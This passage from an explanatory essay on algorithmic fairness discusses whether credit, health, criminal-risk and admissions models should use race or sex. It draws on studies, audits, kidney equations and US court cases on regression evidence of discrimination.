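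Removing a sensitive input is sometimes enough for a model to pass a fairness test. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, tested various models on data about retail borrowers. When gender was an input, their statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the models were fair. Without gender, most of the models passed, but some highly non-linear ones still failed. The result also depended heavily on settings chosen before training.

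They then looked for the inputs responsible and found that some were only weakly correlated with gender and default, so a search for obvious proxies would have missed them. Giving all applicants the same value for one of the responsible inputs could be enough for the model to pass the tests, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining. But passing means only that the test found no statistically significant difference. With a small dataset, a test can miss a real gap, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

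### When the target is biased

A model can also be unfair because of what it predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The programme was for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' future medical costs.

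Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the algorithm automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Someone who needed treatment but didn't get it had low costs, and therefore a low score. The employer that trained its formula on ratings from biased supervisors had the same problem.

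Examining the weights couldn't have revealed this bias, because every input could have had exactly the right weight for predicting cost. Nor could anyone have tested the algorithm by swapping patients' race, since race wasn't an input. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with a measure of health that the algorithm wasn't trying to predict. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

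### Dividing the gap among the inputs

For a linear model, the gap formula shows how much each feature contributes to a gap. In the loan example, ethnicity contributes 0.5 of the 0.85 gap, income 0.2 and the debt ratio 0.15. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) extends this to other models with Shapley values that divide up the gap instead of a prediction, as ordinary Shapley values do.

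To do this, they divide the model's output for each person by that person's group's share of the population, then flip the sign for one of the two groups. The average over everyone is then the difference between the groups' average outputs. They calculate Shapley values for this signed output and average those too. A person's sign always depends on their true group, even when the calculation changes the ethnicity value in the model's input. For a linear model, each input's average Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the groups' averages for that input, as in the gap formula.

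Begley and colleagues tested the method on a model that uses a standard set of US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They retrained the model with a penalty on the influence of sex until its output no longer depended on sex. Sex then had a Shapley value of zero, but the gap between men and women only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. The values for all the inputs still had to add up to the gap, and the contributions of marital status and family relationship had grown. The original and retrained models agreed on more than 98% of people.

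Individual inputs can also have large effects on the gap between groups that offset each other, so an auditor who looked only at the total gap would miss them. When the researchers corrected the model to bring the gap close to zero, marital status and some other inputs still pushed the groups apart, while sex and family relationship pushed them back together.

Decision trees allow a different calculation. A tree sorts people by a series of questions, and the usual importance score for a feature adds up how much the questions about it reduce the tree's errors. Little, Lina and Allen (2023), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores for Interpreting Tree-Based Methods and Surrogates*, add up the change in the group gap instead:

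score of a feature = sum of [share of people at the question × (gap before the question − gap after it)].

A feature's score is positive if the tree's questions about it narrow the gap between the groups' results, and negative if they widen it. In one illustration, a question reduces a measure of the tree's errors from 0.38 to 0.26 and the gap from 0.17 to 0.09. In another, the errors also fall, from 0.38 to 0.34, but the gap rises from 0.17 to 0.29.

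The score depends on the order of the questions. Everyone gets the same prediction before the first question, so that question has no gap to narrow and can only worsen its feature's score. An analyst can also apply the method to other models by training a tree to imitate them, but the scores then describe the tree rather than the model it imitates.

Little, Navarro and colleagues (February 2026) proposed two simpler scores in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*. For the first, they shuffle a feature's values among people, retrain the model and record the change in the gap. For the second, they remove the feature and retrain. Retraining once for every feature is slow, so they train 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the people and a fifth of the features. They then compare the average gap of the models that lack a feature with the average gap of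 all the models.

Since other inputs can take over from the missing one, these scores can differ greatly from a feature's contribution to the current model's gap. For the aware loan formula, the figures are:

| Input | Permutation importance for accuracy | Contribution to the gap of 0.85 | Change in the gap after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | about 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Income | about 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
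| Debt ratio | about 0.4 | 0.15 | 0 |

The last column contains zeros because a least-squares formula with A among its inputs always reproduces the actual gap in missed payments, since its errors are uncorrelated with A. If the lender drops income, the weight on ethnicity grows to make up the 0.2 that income contributed. The scores can also miss proxies that duplicate each other, because when either one is removed, the other can replace it. Little and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their shuffling score and suggest shuffling several features together.

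### Accuracy and the gap

In the table, ethnicity is the least important input for accuracy because the minority is small. It contributes the most to the gap because its full weight is added to the gap. An input's contribution to the gap depends on its weight and on how much the groups' averages differ, not on how much it varies among all applicants. If both groups earned the same on average, income would contribute nothing to the gap but would still be the most important input for accuracy.

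Little and colleagues checked this with artificial data on 1,000 people, with ten features each. Five features affected the outcome, and two of those also differed between the groups. All five mattered for accuracy, but only those two clearly increased the gap. In a German dataset on credit risk, the length and size of the loan helped predict repayment without adding much to the gap between men and women. In the census data, hours worked per week helped with prediction and also added to the gap.

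An analyst can use such comparisons to find candidates for removal, which are inputs that add a lot to the gap and little to accuracy. Marital status in Begley and colleagues' model is a harder case because it contributed more to accuracy than any other input but was also a major source of the gap. Measuring this tradeoff doesn't determine whether a lender or employer should accept it.

### Can a relevant input justify the gap?

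A lender accused of unfairness could reply that the remaining gap of 0.35 comes entirely from income and debt, which affect whether people can repay. Grabowicz and colleagues cite the best-known case of this kind, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and the overall process was judged legal.

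Some definitions of fairness include this reply. *Conditional statistical parity*, as Hurlin and colleagues describe it, requires equal approval rates across groups only among applicants in the same risk class, for example those with similar incomes, job tenure and credit histories. Begley and colleagues' method can divide up the gap that remains after such an adjustment.

It is hard to decide which inputs to adjust for. A blind model gives the same score to any two people with identical inputs, so if the lender adjusts for every input, the gap is always zero. The model would then pass despite its weight of 0.47 on the district. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that a company could claim a business need for any input that improves prediction, and that a model with enough data can combine inputs that each look legitimate into an accurate substitute for race.

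They propose limiting how much influence an input may have, rather than only listing which inputs are allowed. Income may count for no more than it does in a model that also contains ethnicity. By that standard, the lender can defend the 0.35, but not the 0.20 that appeared when proxies took over part of ethnicity's weight. But the limit is only as reliable as the aware formula. Since no one can reliably divide the weight between ethnicity and a close proxy from the records, a lender and an auditor could honestly disagree about how much influence the proxy should have.

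The $10,000 income difference may itself be a result of discrimination by employers. In that case, Grabowicz and colleagues would have the lender correct incomes before using them, which would remove another 0.2 and leave a gap of 0.15. The lender could answer that borrowers repay loans from their actual incomes, not corrected ones. Using corrected incomes would mean charging some borrowers less than their predicted risk warrants and recovering the cost from others. Someone who thinks lenders should help offset discrimination by employers may accept that, but someone who holds lenders responsible only for their own conduct probably won't.

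## Can a weight on a sensitive feature make decisions fairer?

Even with no weight on ethnicity (A), the loan formula gives minority applicants an average score 0.35 higher than everyone else's, because they earn less and have more debt. The lender could close that gap by giving A a weight of −0.35, while a weight of +0.35 would double it to 0.7. Anyone who went by the size of the weight alone would judge the two formulas equally unfair.

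With the same cut-off and applicants as before, the lender could choose among these weights:

| Weight on A | Gap in average score | Minority refused | Majority refused | Meaning of fairness it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 41% | 7% | calibration |
| 0 | 0.35 | 17% | 7% | no direct use of A |
| −0.35 | 0 | 7% | 7% | equal decision rates |

Calibration favours 0.5 only if minority borrowers really do miss that many more payments than others with the same income and debts.

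A decision maker might want a weight on A to make predictions more accurate, as with the biased test, where adding 10 points for one group removed a false gap. Or the decision maker might accept the predictions but want to soften their effect on a disadvantaged group. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* for keeping these aims separate. They think a preference for fairness should change how people use a prediction, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not the prediction itself.

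On that view, the lender would keep the weight at 0.5 and raise the cut-off for minority applicants from 2.5 to 3.35. Its decisions would be the same as with a weight of −0.35 and the original cut-off, because either way it refuses minority applicants whose other inputs give a score of 2.85 or more. But raising the cut-off lets everyone see how large a concession the lender is making.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

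In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a lender's model can't use race or gender. They obtained records of 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. Software approved and priced every loan without human involvement, and the researchers had all the inputs it used. The platform had estimated each borrower's race from surname and address, and gender from first name.

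They first compared the profits on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should earn about the same, so a group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much for its risk. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, and loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. The prices therefore seemed to favour Black borrowers and men.

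Comparing default rates would have been simpler but less informative. Suppose a lender estimates every applicant's risk of default perfectly and approves everyone whose risk is below 10%. If the approved members of one group are mostly just under 10% and those of another are mostly near 2%, the first group will default more often, even though the lender applied the same standard to both.

Coots and colleagues also checked two innocent reasons why profits might differ. A cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, but this lender set higher targets for Black borrowers and men, who were among the riskier groups. Some groups might also be better at turning down expensive offers. The researchers estimated what profits would have been if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and found the same gaps.

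That left errors in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a blind model on the same inputs. Their model clearly underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The real lender's prices showed a similar pattern. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

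They then trained an aware model, which included race and gender and was calibrated for every group. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AUC for predicting default went from 0.665 to 0.667, well within the margin of error. But the predicted effects on applicants were larger:

| Group | Change in approval rate (percentage points) | Change in average interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
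| Black borrowers | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | about +1 | about 0 |
| Women | +1.5 | about 0 |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |

The AUC hardly moves because it depends on how the model ranks all pairs of borrowers, and a small increase in one group's predicted risk changes the order only of pairs whose predicted risks were already close. But a small change is enough for applicants near the cut-off to gain or lose a loan. An auditor who judged race and gender by how much they add to accuracy would have concluded that neither mattered.

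The aware model is fairer by the standard of calibration, since people with the same true risk would pay about the same price. It would correct an overcharge for women. For Black borrowers, the same correction would mean fewer loans and higher prices. On their average loan of about $8,700, an extra 0.8 points costs at most about $70 a year, but losing the loan altogether could cost much more. (Not every lost loan is a loss to the borrower, since defaulting has costs too.)

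Whether Black borrowers should pay for their full predicted risk depends partly on why the blind model underestimates it. Coots and colleagues can't identify the cause, but they mention that groups may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money is short. If past discrimination left Black families with less to lend each other, a perfectly calibrated lender would charge them for the effects of that discrimination.

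The audit has important gaps. Profits on completed loans can't show whether the lender wrongly refused people, and a lender that rejected minority applicants at random could still pass the audit. The estimates of race and gender are imperfect, and the platform could not assign a race to 14.6% of borrowers or a gender to 17%. The approval figures are predictions from the researchers' model, since no lender has tried the change.

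*Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025), a smaller European study, found a similar result for women in 9,707 loans from a Lithuanian lending platform. Men's odds of default were 37% higher than those of women with the same credit rating, age, education and loan size. If such a woman had a 7% risk of default, a comparable man's would be about 9%. Yet the platform charged men and women the same interest, so women were in effect subsidising men.

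### Ranking people within a group

In a linear formula, a single weight on A can't change the order of people within a group. Changing that order requires an interaction between A and other inputs.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a hypothetical city where Black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate, but half of all arrests of Black residents are false. Suppose white defendants average one past arrest and Black defendants average two, and a formula adds 5 points of risk for each arrest. A weight of −5 on being Black would equalise the average scores. However, a Black defendant with no arrests would then score 5 points lower than a white defendant with no arrests, for no good reason. A Black defendant with six arrests, about three of them genuine, would still score 10 points too high. Counting each arrest of a Black defendant as 2.5 points fixes both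 errors on average. A model that doesn't use race can't make this correction because it counts every defendant's arrests the same way.

The same work reports the numbers behind Kleinberg and colleagues' college admissions example. The data followed Americans who entered eighth grade in 1988, including 4,274 white and 469 Black students who later attended a four-year college. The models used students' high school records to predict whether their college grade average would fall below 2.75. The researchers then simulated admissions with separate rankings for Black and white applicants, so they could choose how many of each to admit. If 14% of the admitted class had grades below 2.75, the class could have this share of Black students:

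| Prediction model | Black share of admitted students |
|---|---|
| Without race | 7% |
| Without race, after equalising the groups' average high school results | 11% |
| With race | 19% |

All three versions used race to decide whom to admit, but they differed in how well they identified which Black students would succeed. High school results predicted college results differently for Black and white students, and the blind model had to apply one relationship to both. It placed some Black students among the riskiest fifth of applicants whom the aware model correctly placed in the safest tenth. Equalising the averages helped but couldn't fix those errors.

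The result comes from a simulation, and 469 students is a small sample for estimating a separate relationship. It also treats predicting grades well as the aim of admissions, which many colleges would dispute. But it shows that using race in a prediction can help Black applicants without weakening the admitted class.

### Sex and reoffending

American probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to decide which federal offenders need the most intensive services. The score doesn't take sex into account. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises a 2016 study of 14,310 offenders by Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp. The score predicted new arrests well for both sexes, but it overestimated the risk for women. Among people with "moderate" scores (10 to 12), 37% of women reoffended, compared with 52% of men.

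To reproduce that difference, a logistic model would need a weight of about −0.6 on being a woman, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.5 on ethnicity in the loan formula. Without that weight, the model would treat a moderate-risk woman as considerably more dangerous than she is. A single weight would account for most of the difference in this case, because an increase in the score meant about the same for women as for men.

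The same researchers had found no such problem with race. A given PCRA score meant roughly the same chance of arrest for Black and white offenders, so adding race would have corrected little. Skeem and colleagues therefore object to treating race and sex alike and leaving both out by default. But they studied only one tool, and they measured arrests rather than crimes. If police are more willing to let women go, part of the difference in arrests between the sexes comes from policing.

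Other tools make similar errors. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) finds that COMPAS treats women too harshly and men too gently. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions use separate tools for men and women to avoid the problem.

### Race in a kidney equation

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. A lower estimate means worse function. The standard equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the United States, patients who aren't on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. With a blood test that gave everyone else an estimate of 18, a Black patient got

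18 × 1.159 = 20.9

and had to wait. The race term delayed any Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been between about 17.3 and 20.

The researchers who developed the equation included race to make it more accurate. At the same measured kidney function, Black participants in their data had higher creatinine on average. Doctors often attributed this to greater muscle mass, with little evidence. So the race term had the same purpose as race in the aware lending model, and it also left some Black people worse off.

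In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race. The team that developed it, led by the nephrologist Lesley Inker, compared several equations with direct measurements of kidney function in 4,050 people. These were the median errors, in the units of the estimate:

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
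| 2009, race term crossed out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

By these figures, the 2009 equation treated the groups more equally. Its errors differed by 3.2 between Black patients and others, compared with 7.5 for the new equation. Refitting the equation mostly divided the error between the two groups and did little to reduce the difference that removing the term had created.

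But the direction of the error matters. Overestimating kidney function can delay a referral or a transplant, and Black Americans already had much higher rates of kidney failure. Underestimating it can rule out some drugs or prevent someone from donating a kidney. The US transplant network stopped hospitals from using race-based estimates in 2022, and in January 2023 it told them to restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 candidates had received credit, averaging about two years each.

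Doctors can also reduce the error without using race by measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function. Inker's team found that equations using both cystatin C and creatinine were more accurate than those using creatinine alone and had smaller differences between the groups. If race is standing in for something that a laboratory can measure, measuring it directly is better than using race.

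### Correcting for poorer records

Sometimes the missing information is harder to get. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied predictions of bowel cancer in 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69% of them Black. A family history of the disease is a risk factor. Black participants had slightly higher cancer rates, yet only 5.9% reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of white participants. Black participants were also more likely to say they didn't know. Some relatives' cancers had probably gone undiagnosed or unmentioned, so "no family history" was weaker evidence of low risk in a Black patient's record.

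The researchers compared a blind model with one that included race and an interaction between race and family history. In the blind model, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for everyone. In the aware model, it multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and 1.02 for Black participants. The aware model also gave Black participants without a reported family history 1.38 times the odds of white participants without one.

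Adding race to the model raised the AUC only from 0.606 to 0.613, but more Black people would qualify for screening. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the Black share rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The model without race had underestimated Black participants' risk, and the model with race was better calibrated for both groups. A positive weight on race helps Black patients here because a high risk score leads to extra care, whereas in lending it leads to a refusal.

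But the correction works better for the group than for some of its members. The corrected model adds almost no risk for a Black patient who knows for certain that a parent had bowel cancer, because such reports were poor predictors among Black participants in general. Asking more carefully about family history would help that patient more than a race term does. Zink and colleagues also regard better data as the long-term goal. Their result remained when they accounted for income, education, insurance and other factors, though they accept that poor reporting may not be the only cause.

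In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients who had already had surgery for colorectal cancer. They similarly found that including race and ethnicity improved predictions for minority patients.

### The case for keeping sensitive features out

A man with a moderate PCRA score could complain that a model that includes sex rates him as more dangerous than a woman with the same record because of what other men have done. The 52% figure is true of men in his band as a group, but it may be quite wrong for him. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* gives the usual reply, that all prediction puts people into groups. A model that leaves out sex still rates him by other people's behaviour, and it rates women partly by men's.

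That reply doesn't fully answer the complaint. A criminal record lists things a person did, but people don't choose their race or sex and can't reasonably be asked to change it. For centuries, governments and companies have also denied people votes, jobs and loans because of their race or sex, often citing statistics. Someone can think an official decision shouldn't depend on race even if the statistics are right, just as courts don't convict people because their neighbourhood has a high crime rate.

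A race term can also spread false beliefs. The kidney equation encouraged doctors to think that Black patients' bodies were fundamentally different. Zink and colleagues, who defend some race terms, acknowledge that others rest on dubious data or racist beliefs, and that doctors have mistaken the effects of social conditions for biology. A model that works well can still do this harm, which its accuracy figures don't measure.

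Racial categories are crude. Under the 2009 kidney equation, ticking a different box for race changed the result by 16%, and a patient with one Black parent had no correct box to tick. Zink and colleagues counted anyone who selected "Black" as Black, but counted people as white only if they selected nothing else. Other researchers could reasonably have divided them differently. If the lender in the Coots audit had used its estimates of race to set prices, it would have based some people's prices on the wrong race.

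Whether a sensitive feature should be used also depends on who is using it. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) model a regulator who oversees firms, some of them prejudiced. In their model, a well-meaning public body that makes its own decisions should give its algorithm every useful input, including group membership, and pursue equality by adjusting its decision thresholds. But if a regulator can't see how private firms make decisions, limiting inputs makes sense, because extra inputs also give prejudiced firms more ways to exclude people. If firms must disclose their data, training method and decision rule, the regulator can allow any input that predicts the outcome, because a prejudiced firm can no longer disguise what it is doing.

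Their argument for openness is persuasive, but few regulators have that much access. Even Coots and colleagues, who had unusually good data, never saw the lender's risk score. The model of private firms also assumes that groups with the same observed inputs have the same average outcomes, which isn't true of the loans in the audit. And adjusting thresholds can't correct every biased outcome. If supervisors give all women the lowest rating, an algorithm trained on those ratings can't distinguish good female employees from bad ones, wherever the employer sets the cut-off.

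Of the cases above, using sex in reoffending scores seems the easiest to defend. Leaving it out causes a large error that is simple to correct and can mean harsher treatment for people who pose less risk. Using race in the kidney equation is much harder to defend now that doctors can use a second blood test.

### What the law allows

Coots and colleagues' aware model would be illegal under US credit law because it uses race and gender. When they wrote, the blind model was also open to legal challenge, because courts had recognised disparate-impact claims and the model overcharged women with no basis in their risk. Under the CFPB's 2026 interpretation, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows this overcharging but prohibits the most direct way to correct it.

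Age is an exception. The bureau's rules let a statistically sound credit score use age as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over, so the sign of the weight affects whether it is legal. Lenders can also run special programmes for disadvantaged groups, but in November 2025 the bureau proposed barring for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies.

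American employers have less freedom to correct for bias this way. Since 1991, federal law has prohibited them from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore couldn't add 10 points for one race to correct the biased test, even though doing so would make the predictions more accurate, and would have to find a better test instead.

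Colleges lost most of their freedom to consider race in June 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's admissions policy. According to *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024), admissions processes that used race and ethnicity must now exclude them. That rules out the method that produced the 19% in the simulation. In criminal justice, by contrast, Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted in 2016 that a risk score could use gender to improve accuracy.

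These bans don't cover every use of sensitive data. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that American law allows developers to consider race when they check their data, reconsider what the model should predict or test its results. Giving the model a person's race at prediction time is the riskiest step legally, though the article suggests some versions may be defensible. The distinction matters because methods that use sensitive data only in training can't do everything an aware model can. For example, averaging A out of the loan formula stops proxies from taking over its weight but wouldn't correct the overestimate of women's risk.

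A 2004 European Union directive prohibits using sex to set different prices for insurance and related financial services. It originally let countries make exceptions, but the EU's Court of Justice struck that provision down in 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats. *Gender as a Risk Factor* treats the rule as covering consumer loans as well. A newer directive on consumer credit, which applies from November 20, 2026, bars lenders from using particularly sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion and health, to assess whether someone can repay.

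The EU's AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. A European lender may therefore be able to use ethnicity to check whether its model overcharges a minority, but it can't simply add ethnicity to the score to correct the overcharging.

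## Does a race or sex coefficient fitted to past decisions show discrimination?

Outsiders often can't read the rule behind a decision, because loan officers and juries don't follow a written formula or a company keeps its formula secret. They can still collect past decisions, fit a regression to them and look at the coefficient on race or sex. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011), a guide for American judges, lists sex and race discrimination among the kinds of case that use multiple regression most often.

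A coefficient of this kind is different from the weight of 0.5 on ethnicity (A) in the loan formula. The formula uses the 0.5 to calculate scores, so deleting it would change them. The outsider's coefficient plays no part in the decisions. It estimates how differently two groups fared, on average, among people who were alike on the other inputs in the regression. If the outsider had the lender's scores and exactly the inputs that the formula uses, the regression would recover the 0.5. With a different set of inputs, the coefficient could be much larger, zero or negative.

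### A missing qualification

Suppose loan officers pay attention to applicants' savings and ignore ethnicity. In both groups they approve 90% of applicants who have savings and 50% of those who don't. With 2,000 applicants, the results might be:

| | Approved, with savings | Approved, without savings | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1,215 of 1,350 | 225 of 450 | 80% |
| Minority | 45 of 50 | 75 of 150 | 60% |

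An outsider who has no data on savings regresses approval on ethnicity and gets a coefficient of −0.20, as if belonging to the minority cost an applicant 20 percentage points. Adding savings to the regression brings the coefficient to zero. This error is called *omitted-variable bias*, and in a linear regression its size is

bias = effect of the missing input × difference between the groups in that input,

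or 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.75) = −0.20. If the regression contains other inputs, the relevant difference is the one that remains among people who are alike on those inputs. The same thing happened in reverse when the lender retrained its formula without ethnicity. There, proxies took over the weight of the missing ethnicity, and here ethnicity takes over the effect of the missing savings.

Omitted-variable bias can also hide discrimination. Suppose the officers do take 20 points off every minority applicant's chance of approval, but 75% of minority applicants have savings, compared with 25% of majority applicants. Both groups then have an approval rate of 60%, and the coefficient on ethnicity is zero in a regression that omits savings.

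Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, say that omitted-variable bias is the norm. Nobody can record everything a loan officer or police officer noticed, and most of what is left out is probably at least weakly correlated with race or sex.

### A control that hides unfairness

Controlling for every available input, which statisticians call a "kitchen sink" regression, can hide discrimination because some inputs shouldn't be controlled for. Jung and colleagues quote the legal scholar Ian Ayres on *Griggs*, in which a power company had an unjustified diploma requirement. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shrunk the measured racial gap, even though the employees were complaining about the diploma requirement itself.

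Jung and colleagues' later *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* illustrates this with a small model. The company promotes only people with diplomas, and their chance of promotion rises evenly from zero for the newest employee to 100% for the longest-serving. Length of service is unrelated to race. If 75% of white employees and 25% of Black employees have diplomas, the company promotes 37.5% of white employees and 12.5% of Black employees. Regressing promotion on length of service and race gives a coefficient of −0.25 on race. Adding the diploma and its interaction with length of service reduces that coefficient to zero. Ayres calls this *included-variable bias*.

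As with savings, adding the diploma to the regression brings the coefficient to zero, and a table of past decisions can't show whether the diploma belongs there. Savings belong because they affect whether people repay. The diploma doesn't belong in a test for disparate impact, but if the question is only whether the company used race directly, a coefficient of zero is the right answer.

Controlling for a biased input causes a similar problem. If supervisors underrate women and the company bases pay on those ratings, a pay regression that controls for ratings can have a coefficient of zero on sex.

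### Frisks in New York

Most real inputs are partly relevant, so neither including them nor leaving them out is quite right. Jung and colleagues' solution is to let each input count only as far as it predicts the outcome that the decision maker cares about. They first estimate every person's risk from all the inputs, including race. They then fit

log-odds of the decision = constant + θ × group + a function of estimated risk,

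where θ measures how differently the decision maker treats people of equal risk in the two groups.

They applied this method to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they suspect a weapon, and they frisked 44% of white, 57% of Black and 58% of Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of a frisk, relative to those for white pedestrians, depended heavily on the controls:

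| Controls | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | about 2.0 | about 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | about 2.0 | about 1.6 |

Controlling for everything lowers the figure because officers recorded things like "furtive movements", which correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Controlling for risk raises it above the raw figure because stopped white pedestrians were more likely to be armed (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians).

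A figure of 2.0 doesn't show that officers used race. Jung and colleagues also simulated frisks whose probability depended on the recorded circumstances but not on race. The risk-adjusted odds were still 1.6 for Black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians, because the simulated officers, like the real ones, responded to circumstances that had little to do with weapons. The kitchen-sink regression correctly showed almost no direct use of race in the same data. The two regressions measure different kinds of unfairness, so an analyst has to decide which kind is at issue before choosing the controls.

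The risk-adjusted figure depends on risk estimates based on people whom officers frisked. If officers saw warning signs they didn't write down, those estimates could be wrong for the people they didn't frisk. Jung and colleagues tested this by assuming an unrecorded factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The disparities shrank but didn't disappear. They also treat finding weapons as the only legitimate reason for a frisk, apart from differences between locations. Someone who thinks frisks deter crime in other ways could dispute that.

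### Two Supreme Court cases

The US Supreme Court considered regressions of past decisions in two cases a year apart. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service and the federal government challenged racial gaps in the service's salaries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Petitioners* (1985), the gaps began with a state policy, before 1965, of paying Black employees less. The challengers offered regressions in which a Black employee earned $331 less in 1974, and $395 less in 1975, than a white employee with the same job title, education and length of service.

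In *Bazemore v. Friday*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the appeals court was wrong to reject the regressions for leaving out some measurable influences on pay. Justice William Brennan explained, in a concurring opinion whose reasons the whole Court adopted, that a missing variable normally affects how much a regression proves, not whether a court may consider it. He allowed that some regressions could be too incomplete to be relevant. The Court told the appeals court to consider the regressions along with the other evidence, without declaring that the coefficient settled the matter.

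Two years later, in *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit required an employer who objects to a missing factor to show that including it "would weaken the showing of a salary disparity". This requirement is sensible because, by the formula for omitted-variable bias, a missing factor can explain a gap only if it affects pay and differs between the groups. But neither rule deals with included-variable bias. If the extension service had kept Black employees out of the better jobs, controlling for job title would have hidden that part of the discrimination.

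In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the coefficient was far larger and the Court refused to act on it. Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom Georgia had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases by David Baldus and two colleagues. The raw rates of death sentences were:

| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
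| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

Overall, 4% of Black defendants and 7% of white defendants in Georgia received the death penalty, so the state appeared harsher to white defendants when the victim's race was left out. After the researchers controlled for 39 nonracial factors, killing a white victim multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3, while being a Black defendant multiplied them by only 1.1.

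The opinion describes the first figure as "4.3 times as likely", which is roughly right only when death sentences are rare. Baldus testified that race mattered most in cases of middling severity, where juries had a real choice. In those cases, 14.4% of defendants with Black victims and 34.4% of those with white victims received death sentences. If a defendant has a 14.4% chance of a death sentence, multiplying the odds by 4.3 raises that chance to 42%, which is 2.9 times as likely.

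The federal district court had found the study's data untrustworthy, partly because the questionnaires didn't capture every aggravating or mitigating circumstance. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid but ruled against McCleskey, five to four. It accepted that statistics can prove intent to discriminate in the selection of jury pools and in employment cases. But it held that McCleskey had to prove that the decision makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, and that an average over many prosecutors and juries couldn't prove this. Because sentencing depends on discretion, the Court required "exceptionally clear proof" that this discretion had been abused.

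An average can't show what one jury was thinking. But if the victim's race caused the whole gap in the middle range, about 20 of every 34 death sentences for killing white people would not have occurred had the victims been Black. The Court also worried that accepting McCleskey's argument would invite similar challenges to other punishments. That is a reason for a court to be cautious, but it has no bearing on whether the coefficient measured discrimination.

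### ProPublica's regression of COMPAS scores

ProPublica based its case against COMPAS on error rates and a regression. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica predicted whether each of 6,172 defendants would get a medium or high score rather than a low one. The controls were sex, age bracket, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person was arrested again within two years. The coefficient on being Black was 0.477, nearly seven times its standard error, and ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

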